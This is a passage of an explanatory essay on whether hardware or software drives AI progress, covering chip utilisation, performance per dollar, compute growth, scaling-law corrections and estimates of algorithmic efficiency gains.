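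The figure depends on which of the chip's speed ratings is used. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the rated speed, so a run at 40% of the 16-bit rating is at only about 20% of the 8-bit rating. Some of the apparent waste therefore comes from the developer not using a faster number format.

The headroom Fu describes is real but limited, because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip. A developer using 20% can gain at most a factor of five. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so perfect utilisation would supply one more year of growth. Like the gains on Dettmers's list, this one could be made only once.

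The low figures for inference partly support Dettmers, because many of the idle circuits are waiting for data from memory. Software can help by grouping requests from many users, so the chip reads each weight once for the whole group. But this requires many users at the same time, and Dettmers notes that large models run efficiently only with a large user base.

Fu's point about older chips has better support. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that, for leading chips since the V100, which Carlsmith used in his 2020 comparison, the median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Larger data centres have also opened since the essay. By Epoch AI's count, the biggest had the computing power of about 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips in August 2024 and about 760,000 in May 2026. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 20% utilisation, the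 newer data centre could do about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, some 2.6 times the largest training run Epoch lists.

### Performance per dollar since 2018

Dettmers's claim about a peak in 2018 is easy to test. Epoch AI added up the rated performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter and divided it by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. It measured performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip doesn't score higher merely for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. On this measure, performance per dollar rose about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025.

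Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. In mid-2024, someone could quite reasonably have concluded that performance per dollar had stopped improving.

Epoch also calculates that the GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's P100. But the P100 dates from 2016, so some of that gain came before Dettmers's supposed peak. Chips introduced after 2018 give a fairer test.

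| Chip | On sale from | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 0.65 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 0.80 in early 2023, 1.00 in late 2025 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2024 | 1.76 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2025 | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2024 | 4.38 |
| Google TPU v6e | 2024 | 5.88 |

From the A100 to the GB300, performance per dollar rose about 3.6-fold in five years, or 29% a year. That is slower than 49% a year, but it means performance per dollar did not peak in 2018. The Amazon and Google chips look especially cheap partly because Epoch uses what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its profit. All the figures use rated speeds, so they leave out any speed lost while chips wait for memory.

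Dettmers has a stronger case about precision. Epoch's overview of AI chips supports the view that developers had taken most of the easy gains by 2025, as common number formats shrank from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Halving the format three times, from 32 bits to 4, makes chips about eight times faster, and nobody can repeat that gain. Later chips will have to improve through denser circuits and better memory and packaging. There is still little evidence on Nvidia's Rubin generation. Its first production shipments brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), but Epoch's price series ends before those shipments began.

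### Limits from physics and mathematics

Dettmers often calls his limits physical, but they are much tighter than the Landauer limit of about 3 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit. A B200 draws about 1,000 watts, so at 9 × 10^15 operations per second it uses roughly 10^-13 joules per operation, about 40 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit.

A real multiplication erases more than one bit, because the circuit discards its intermediate results. If each operation had to erase 100 bits, the chip would still use about 400,000 times the minimum. The B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, which came out four years earlier. At that pace, closing the gap would take nearly fifty years.

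Thermodynamics therefore leaves plenty of room for chips to improve, but this is only weak evidence against Dettmers. Knowing the Landauer limit does not give engineers a way to build a chip that approaches it. Chips could stop improving long before they reach that limit because memory is too slow or new factories cost too much.

Better mathematics might also reduce the arithmetic chips have to do. Multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers, makes up most of a neural network's arithmetic. The ordinary method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n^3 multiplications. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that lowers it to 9/4, or 2.25, and outside researchers have since re-proved the result. An AI-generated proof that no method can go lower followed in November, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent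 of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

This may not speed up any AI model, because an exponent describes only how the work grows as matrices become very large. Suppose a fast method needs C × n^2.25 operations for matrices n numbers wide, where C is a fixed number that reflects its overheads. It is faster than the ordinary method only when n^0.75 is greater than C. For matrices 10,000 numbers wide, n^0.75 is 1,000, so if C were a million, the fast method would be 1,000 times slower. It would be faster only for matrices more than 100 million numbers wide. A fast method might also move more data, and when one user is waiting for an answer, the chip already spends most of its time reading weights rather than calculating.

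### More chips, power and money

Better chips explain only about a quarter of the growth in training compute. According to Epoch figures cited in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, the number of chips used to train leading models has grown about 1.7-fold a year since 2018, the length of training runs 1.5-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* attributes about 27% of the growth to better chips, 40% to more chips and the rest to longer runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found an even split for the leading AI supercomputers, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing about 1.6-fold a year.

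OpenAI's data centres show the same thing on a larger scale. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that their power capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that their computing power rose from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s to 1.7 million over the same two years. Power capacity grew about 9.5-fold and computing power 17-fold, so OpenAI got most of the increase by adding power and chips, while computing power per gigawatt rose about 1.8-fold.

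These figures undermine Dettmers's account of the past. Chips that improve by 30% or 40% a year could not by themselves have increased training compute fivefold each year, so spending already had to grow exponentially. But the figures make his worry about the future more serious, because spending cannot keep growing at this rate.

Growth in supply has already slowed. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the total. Together they had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch's newsletter. If they start with 20% and their compute grows a third faster than the world total, which includes their own, they will have about 80% within five years. After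 that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the whole industry's.

Keeping up fourfold annual growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. Such spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of the world's economic output. Even if it only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up the economy. In June 2026, its *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at five large cloud companies would exceed their operating cash flow within months.

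Manufacturing capacity also limits how many chips developers can buy, whatever their budget. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced AI chips, three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Epoch's overview describes memory as perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, expects ASML's machines to become the main constraint by 2030. He is less worried about electricity in the United States. Power still affects how quickly developers can use their chips, because a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as the chips inside it, and chips without a grid connection sit in warehouses.

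So far buyers want more chips than they can get. Dettmers warned that AI hardware could become a liability, especially if developers with fewer chips kept catching up through better methods. According to Observer, Nvidia reported in November 2026 that customers renewing long-term rentals of its older Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, were paying up to twice the original rate. Rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its introduction. Yet the price of AI output per token had fallen nearly 60% since May. Providers were probably getting more tokens from each hour of chip time, as Fu expected, while demand grew even faster. The high rents are good evidence that compute limits sales of AI services, but weaker evidence that it limits research, since the same shortage would appear if every additional chip went to serving customers.

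### Model progress since the essay

Dettmers wrote in an essay that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau in AI progress. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, released three weeks before the essay, a score of 154 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166. That gain of 12 points in ten months almost exactly matches the pace of 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since September 2024. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI changed the index's method in November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*.

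The first of Dettmers's "one, maybe two" years has therefore passed without a visible slowdown. The second runs to the end of 2027, and Epoch's spending figures suggest that growth in compute may slow a few years after that even if chips keep improving. His general rule also fits the data so far, because the index has risen by a steady number of points while training compute has multiplied. Progress should slow along with the supply of chips if extra compute produced most of those points, but developers may be able to sustain it with much slower growth in hardware if most came from better training methods.

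## Training experiments that compare old and new algorithms

Developers usually change their chips, methods and data together, so researchers can rarely tell from the finished models which change produced an improvement. To separate the causes, they can train models from scratch with an old method and a new one, count the FLOP each uses, and calculate how many fewer the new method needs to reach the same result.

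Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated a rate of progress that implies a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which algorithms were responsible and could account for a gain of about 3,360-fold. Most of that gain came from two changes whose value grows with compute.

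### The LSTM and the Transformer

A language model learns to predict the next token from the tokens before it. Before 2017, the leading designs included the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text in order. Its memory is a fixed-size list of numbers, and after each token it keeps some and overwrites others. Whatever it retains from the start of a long passage has to fit in that list.

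For each new token, the Transformer uses a mechanism called attention to calculate how relevant every earlier token is and draw information from the relevant ones. If a sentence begins with "the keys" and reaches its verb forty words later, a Transformer can get the plural directly from "keys", while an LSTM has to preserve it through forty updates to its memory.

The two designs also use hardware differently. An LSTM must process tokens one after another, while a Transformer in training can process them all at once, as Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. This suits chips with thousands of circuits working in parallel, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Gundlach and colleagues counted FLOP, not hours, so the gains they measured exclude any time a Transformer saves by keeping more of the chip busy.

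### Gains that depend on compute

The experiments compare models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. At a loss of 5.3, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 200, and at 4.4 about 1 in 80. Text is never fully predictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 1.9 for their data. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that loss has also long been the company's main measure of progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

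Researchers usually give the compute-equivalent gain of a new method as a single number. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method reaches some loss with C FLOP, the new one reaches it with C/f(C). If f(C) is 2 at every scale, the new method halves the compute needed. If f(C) rises with C, the improvement is scale-dependent, and the gain measured on a small computer will be lower than the gain on a large one.

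### Changing one component at a time

The team began with a modern Transformer of only 3.6 million weights. They replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version, then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | What it does | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU in place of GeLU | Transforms the numbers inside each layer | 1.17 |
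| Rotary in place of sinusoidal encoding | Represents the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| Normalising before each block instead of after it | Keeps the numbers in a steady range | 1.87 |
| AdamW in place of SGD | Decides how to adjust the weights | 1.67 |
| Cosine schedule in place of older ones | Changes the size of the adjustments during training | under 1.05 |

These gains are small, and their combined effect was less than their product. The researchers built a "Retro" Transformer with the older activation function, position encoding, normalisation and schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro version, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, multiplying the gains gives 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model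 T engine into a modern car. The engine would probably do worse there than in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

The size of this shortfall is uncertain because the combined figures come from curves fitted across many model sizes, while the separate gains come from individual runs. When only individual runs are used, the modern Transformer beat the Retro one by 2.7 times, much closer to 3.55. Either way, these refinements explain only a tiny part of a 22,000-fold gain.

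### The same comparison at larger sizes

The team then trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, tuning the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) separately for each design. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips. In each family the loss above the 1.9 floor fell as a power of compute:

L − 1.9 = A × C^−α

A larger α means that extra compute reduces the loss faster. The fitted values were 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

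To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer, and to reach 4.4 it needed 29 times as much. The gap widens because the two scaling exponents differ. If the old method has exponent a and the new one b, the gain f(C) grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b), where C is the old method's compute. Here 1 − 0.067/0.093 is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. For the Retro and modern Transformers the same calculation gives 0.04, so a tenfold increase adds only about 10%. The gain from refinements since 2017 therefore looks almost independent of scale, while the gain from the change of architecture appears to grow with it.

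The 29-fold figure itself seems to involve some extrapolation. The fitted curve implies that an LSTM needs about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4, but at the experiment's 40 tokens per weight, the largest LSTM would have used only about 10^17.

### A mistake about model size

The other scale-dependent change needed no new architecture. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded from mostly small training runs that extra compute should go mainly into larger models. They recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3 accordingly had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight.

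Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and reached a different rule, that model size and the amount of training text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in the compute budget. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight. Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher, a model four times its size trained on 300 billion tokens. It clearly beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks.

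The two rules disagree about the exponent a in the statement that the best model size grows as C^a. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the disagreement to errors of method. They reproduced Kaplan's set-up on one body of web text and got 0.84. Then they made three corrections:

- Kaplan's count of FLOP left out the model's last layer, which does about 10% of the work in the larger models but 90% in the smallest. Including it lowered the exponent to 0.71.
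- Training starts with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan used the same long warm-up for every model, so small models needed extra text just to get past it. Shortening it gave 0.60.
- Small models trained best with smaller batches of text and different optimiser settings. Tuning these for each size gave 0.50, which is Hoffmann's rule.

Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the discrepancy with Kaplan's results on how the learning rate falls later in training, but that turned out to matter little. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) started from Chinchilla's formula, left out the weights that represent the vocabulary, and kept to model sizes like Kaplan's. They obtained an exponent close to the 0.73 that Kaplan had reported after adjusting for batch size.

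Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much compute the wrong rule wastes. At 10^19 FLOP the factor is almost exactly 1, so the rule wastes almost no compute. The factor rises to 1.2 at 10^20, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, suggests that the correction took until 2022 partly because the error made little difference until training runs became huge, and looking for it meant paying for many large runs.

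Large training runs exposed the mistake, but they were not strictly necessary for finding it. Porian and colleagues recovered the right rule with experiments that used less than a thousandth of Chinchilla's training compute, though it helped that they already knew something was wrong. Scale also tends to remove the three errors without anyone noticing them, because in a big enough run the last layer is a small share of the computation, a fixed warm-up is a small share of the training, and the settings matter less.

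### How the gains add up

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold at a compute budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. Moving from the LSTM to an early Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule gives 352-fold, and switching to Chinchilla's rule gives another 3.7-fold, for a combined gain of about 1,300-fold. The remaining factor of about 2.6 comes mostly from the mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its weights for each token. The team took its gain of 2 from other studies.

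Because the gains multiply, their shares add up only on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total, since the natural logarithm of 1,300 is about 7.17 and that of 3,360 is about 8.12. The Transformer alone makes up 72%.

For small models trained with 10^16 FLOP, all the algorithmic progress of the period may give only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years. Most of the period's software progress helped only people who could also buy much more hardware.

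This complicates estimates of effective compute, which multiply growth in hardware by growth in software as if they were separate. If developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of their training runs, comparing each year's model with an LSTM would still have shown steady algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with mixture-of-experts models. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by about 63% a year as compute rises when measured against an LSTM, but does not grow when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Some of the threefold annual gain that forecasters credit to software would therefore disappear if training runs stopped growing.

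How much would disappear is harder to judge. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because compute was growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The experiments cannot rule this out, since they tested only methods that researchers developed while compute was growing.

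### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest runs used around 10^17 FLOP, and the 3,360-fold figure applies at 1.3 × 10^22, about five orders of magnitude higher, so small errors in the slopes greatly change the estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. An earlier abstract of the study, for the 2026 ICML conference, gave 6,930-fold, about twice the current estimate. The share due to the two scale-dependent changes was nearly the same in the abstract, at close to 90%, and stayed above half in the sensitivity tests.

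Older comparisons partly check the extrapolation. The fitted curves imply that the Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 budgets. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports that the Transformer surpassed an earlier translation system with 61 times less training compute, and Sanderson and colleagues estimate a factor of 20 to 50 from published translation results. These figures agree fairly well, given their different tasks and baselines, and support the extrapolation for roughly its first two orders of magnitude. Nobody has trained an LSTM with 10^22 FLOP to check the rest, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that scale-dependence might itself change with scale.

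The comparison may also have disadvantaged the LSTM. The main experiment used a single LSTM design with one layer, though two layers did worse at every size the team tried. The training procedure traced the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens, while the Transformer could use 128. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but very little time on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a thorough search for better settings might narrow the gap, as later work did for SGD, an optimiser long considered much worse than Adam for Transformers.

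The calculation probably also errs in the other direction, because it treats the mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain keeps growing with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The estimates differ widely, but if either is roughly right, scale-dependent changes account for more than 88%.

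### Could progress continue on fixed hardware?

Sanderson and colleagues had already divided algorithms into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help about equally at any scale. They classed the Transformer and the mixture of experts as compute-dependent, and estimated from published results that their gains were 20 to 50 and 7 to 11, respectively. They classed rotary encoding and layer normalisation as compute-independent, with estimated gains of about 1.7 each. They then tested several methods on small GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million weights.

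| Method | Gain at 50 million weights | Gain at 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (dependent) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (dependent) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation (independent) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding (independent) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The two independent methods plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient. Multi-query attention shares some stored information across the parts of the attention mechanism, and sparse attention looks at only some of the earlier tokens. Both had gains below 1 on the smaller model and about 1 on the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that restricting hardware would slow progress but could not stop it, because the independent methods work at every scale.

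The paper's table weakens this conclusion, because the combined gain of the supposedly independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline continued, the methods would be worth little at the frontier, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The results for the dependent methods are also inconsistent. On the larger model, both ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's definition should have given a gain of at least 1. The experiment shows that better methods can help someone with very little compute, but not that such methods could sustain the recent rate of progress.

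FlashAttention speeds up training in a way that neither team's main measure captures. It rearranges the attention calculation so that the chip moves less data to and from its slower memory. The FLOP count stays about the same, so the measured gain was a factor close to 1, but training time for the larger model fell from 484 minutes to 320.

### Data and post-training

The nearest thing to a larger replication is *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), which includes experiments on data that Gundlach and colleagues did not run. Patel and Han took a public model recipe and a public collection of text for each stage from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP, about a hundred times the compute of the largest LSTM run. Loss is not comparable across different texts, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

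Better data gave a 12-fold gain over the period, and better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The recipes start with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so the study does not test the switch to the Transformer, the most important step in Gundlach's account. It does support the claim that refinements to the Transformer have added little at small scale. The two gains again combined to less than their product, which would be 44-fold. The joint improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

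A 12-fold gain from data is much larger than the threefold gain that Gundlach and colleagues considered plausible from the literature but left out of their total. Some of the difference probably comes from how the gain was measured, because a collection rich in educational text may help more with benchmark questions than with predicting ordinary web pages. The gain may also shrink in larger models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has to be selective about what it learns, while a large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text, and that strict filtering leaves too little text for a huge training run. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but hurt once compute was high enough. If so, better data partly substitutes for hardware, whereas the Transformer becomes more valuable as hardware grows.

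They also doubt that efficiency is the right way to value model research. Many improvements keep very large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory. An experiment on small models barely measures this benefit, because small models rarely have those problems. These improvements would make software progress depend on hardware even more than the measured gains suggest.

Post-training, the training that follows pretraining, is a bigger omission. Much of it now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a computer rewards its successes. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, now chief scientist at Anthropic, published figures that show how little of post-training's effect appears in pretraining loss. According to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's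 internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's data as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and a large improvement since.

Gundlach's results therefore explain much of the progress in predicting text up to 2023, but a smaller part of the progress since then. The gains from post-training may also depend on scale, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before reinforcement learning can reward it. Forethought notes several studies in which reinforcement learning on small models levelled off far below what larger models achieved. But no public experiment has yet measured how the compute-equivalent gain from post-training changes with scale, in the way Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer.

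## The record of released models

Released models are far larger than the ones in these experiments, and their scores reflect better data and post-training as well as better architectures. Researchers have tried to separate the contributions of compute and software by tracking the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, or by fitting a formula to many models.

### Tracing a fixed capability

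To trace a capability, a researcher picks a score, finds the first model that reached it, and looks for later models that reached it with less compute. If the smallest training run that reaches the score falls from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP in a year, software progress was tenfold.

In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher estimated how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given capability level fell, using models released between 2023 and 2025. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and drew a separate trend line for each capability level. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. An average using weights he chose by judgement gave a fall of about 60-fold a year, equivalent to halving every two months.

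Each line is fitted to a handful of models, so one unusual model can change it completely. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar capability and using about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. More likely, Grok 4 was inefficient for its size.

This method also measures how fast developers catch up, which isn't quite the same as how fast software improves. Unlike the leader, a developer trying to match an existing model knows the goal is achievable, may know roughly how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Scher's rates are therefore probably higher than the rate at which a leading developer could improve with fixed hardware, and that slower rate matters more for determining what holds back AGI.

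### Fitting a formula

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) takes the other approach. It first puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, so two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through models that share benchmarks with both. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65, and the best available model has improved by about 0.55 units a year.

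They then related capability C to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the capability that extra compute adds when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because Meta trained the different sizes in each family with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. Subtracting the effect of compute from the capability of each leading model leaves b, which rose by 0.297 units a year.

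If b rises by 0.297 and the developer only wants the old level of capability, ln F can fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77. The compute F can then fall by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, which is the paper's central estimate of software progress per year.

On the same numbers, fivefold annual growth in training compute adds 0.27 units at k = 0.168 and software adds 0.30, so each accounts for about half of the progress. The sum, 0.57, is close to the observed 0.55, but this is only weak confirmation, because b is defined as the progress that compute doesn't explain.

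The table repeats the calculation for each LLaMA family to show how much the result depends on k. The last column is based on the assumption that training compute grows fivefold a year.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Annual rise in b | Annual fall in compute needed | Software's share of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 51% |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 45% |
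| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 67% |

The annual fall in compute varies by a factor of five, but software's share ranges only from a little under half to two-thirds. When k is small, even a modest improvement takes an enormous amount of extra compute, so any software gain looks huge when expressed as compute. The share is probably more useful for deciding between hardware and software, but it is based on only twelve LLaMA models.

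### Whitfill's objection

Compute and software have both improved steadily, so their effects are hard to separate statistically, and the results depend heavily on the method. Ho and colleagues found that software progress was about threefold a year when they estimated k from all their models together, but 20-fold when they used a simple regression on compute and release date.

The low figure is biased because recent models tend to have both more compute and better software, so a single line fitted to models of all ages attributes some of software's effect to compute. Using families of models built with one recipe avoids this.

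Epoch AI's 2026 review of the evidence describes a related problem raised by Parker Whitfill. An earlier statistical model by Anson Ho, who also wrote the review, treated software quality as depending only on the date, as if all developers had equally good methods at any given time. If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, their lead will look like an effect of compute, and Ho's model will understate software progress. If the developers with poor methods spend the most on compute, it will overstate software progress. Whitfill argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than Ho had estimated, and Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

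### How the estimates compare

The older figure of about threefold a year comes from the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that Gundlach's team set out to explain. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also estimated a threefold rate in a 2025 study.

| Estimate | What it covers | Annual fall in compute needed | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
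| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models since 2023 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The estimates hardly contradict one another, because their ranges overlap so much. Some of the increase from 3 to 10 may also be real. The older study covered only pretraining and ended in 2023, before developers learned to train models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI credits the early reasoning models with a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards. This suggests an acceleration, but their procedure also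 found one in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

On a logarithmic scale, if compute grows fivefold and software progress is tenfold, software accounts for 59% of the growth in effective compute. If software progress is threefold, its share is 41%. The ends of Epoch AI's 80% interval for software progress, 2 and 50, give shares of 30% and 71%. Software progress would have to be well outside that interval for either hardware or software to account for nearly all of the growth.

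Some individual releases show a more lopsided split between hardware and software. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 less than six months later, in August. The difference between them is 0.56 units, equal to a full year of ordinary progress, and GPT-5 used less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model, and the gain looks clearly due to software.

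But AI companies also use hardware outside the final training run. GPT-5's score is for its high setting, which uses more compute for each answer. Companies also use most of their compute for experiments, which the figure for the final run doesn't include. So the example shows that capability can rise without larger training runs, but not that it can rise without more hardware.

### Better data and other explanations

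A tenfold efficiency gain each year is hard to reconcile with how little the models' designs have changed. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. At tenfold a year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, yet both models are recognisably Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that efficiency gains depend on scale explains part of this discrepancy.

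Beren Millidge argues that most of the rest is better data. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages, but they now use heavily processed text, much of it generated by other models and aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, and Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

Developers can get particularly effective training data from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. In a study of released models, that would look like a thirtyfold software gain, but developers had to train the teacher first. Some measured software progress therefore depends on hardware that the researchers didn't count.

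How much distillation affects the estimate is unclear. Ho, Denain and colleagues found sixfold progress when they excluded models they knew to be distilled and fivefold when they included them, so the known cases make little difference. But developers often don't disclose distillation, and Ho thinks OpenAI may have partly distilled even o3, one of its leading models in 2025, from GPT-4.5.

Byrnes reaches a much lower rate of progress for the learning algorithms themselves. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he guesses that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, they have become less than ten times as efficient since 2018, or about 30% better a year. He checks his account against nanochat, a small model that Andrej Karpathy trained for $73. It matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, on a set of knowledge and reasoning tasks. Byrnes suggests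 how the 600-fold saving might break down:

- sixfold from cheaper hardware
- fivefold from better learning algorithms
- 2.5-fold from making fuller use of the chips
- eightfold from better data

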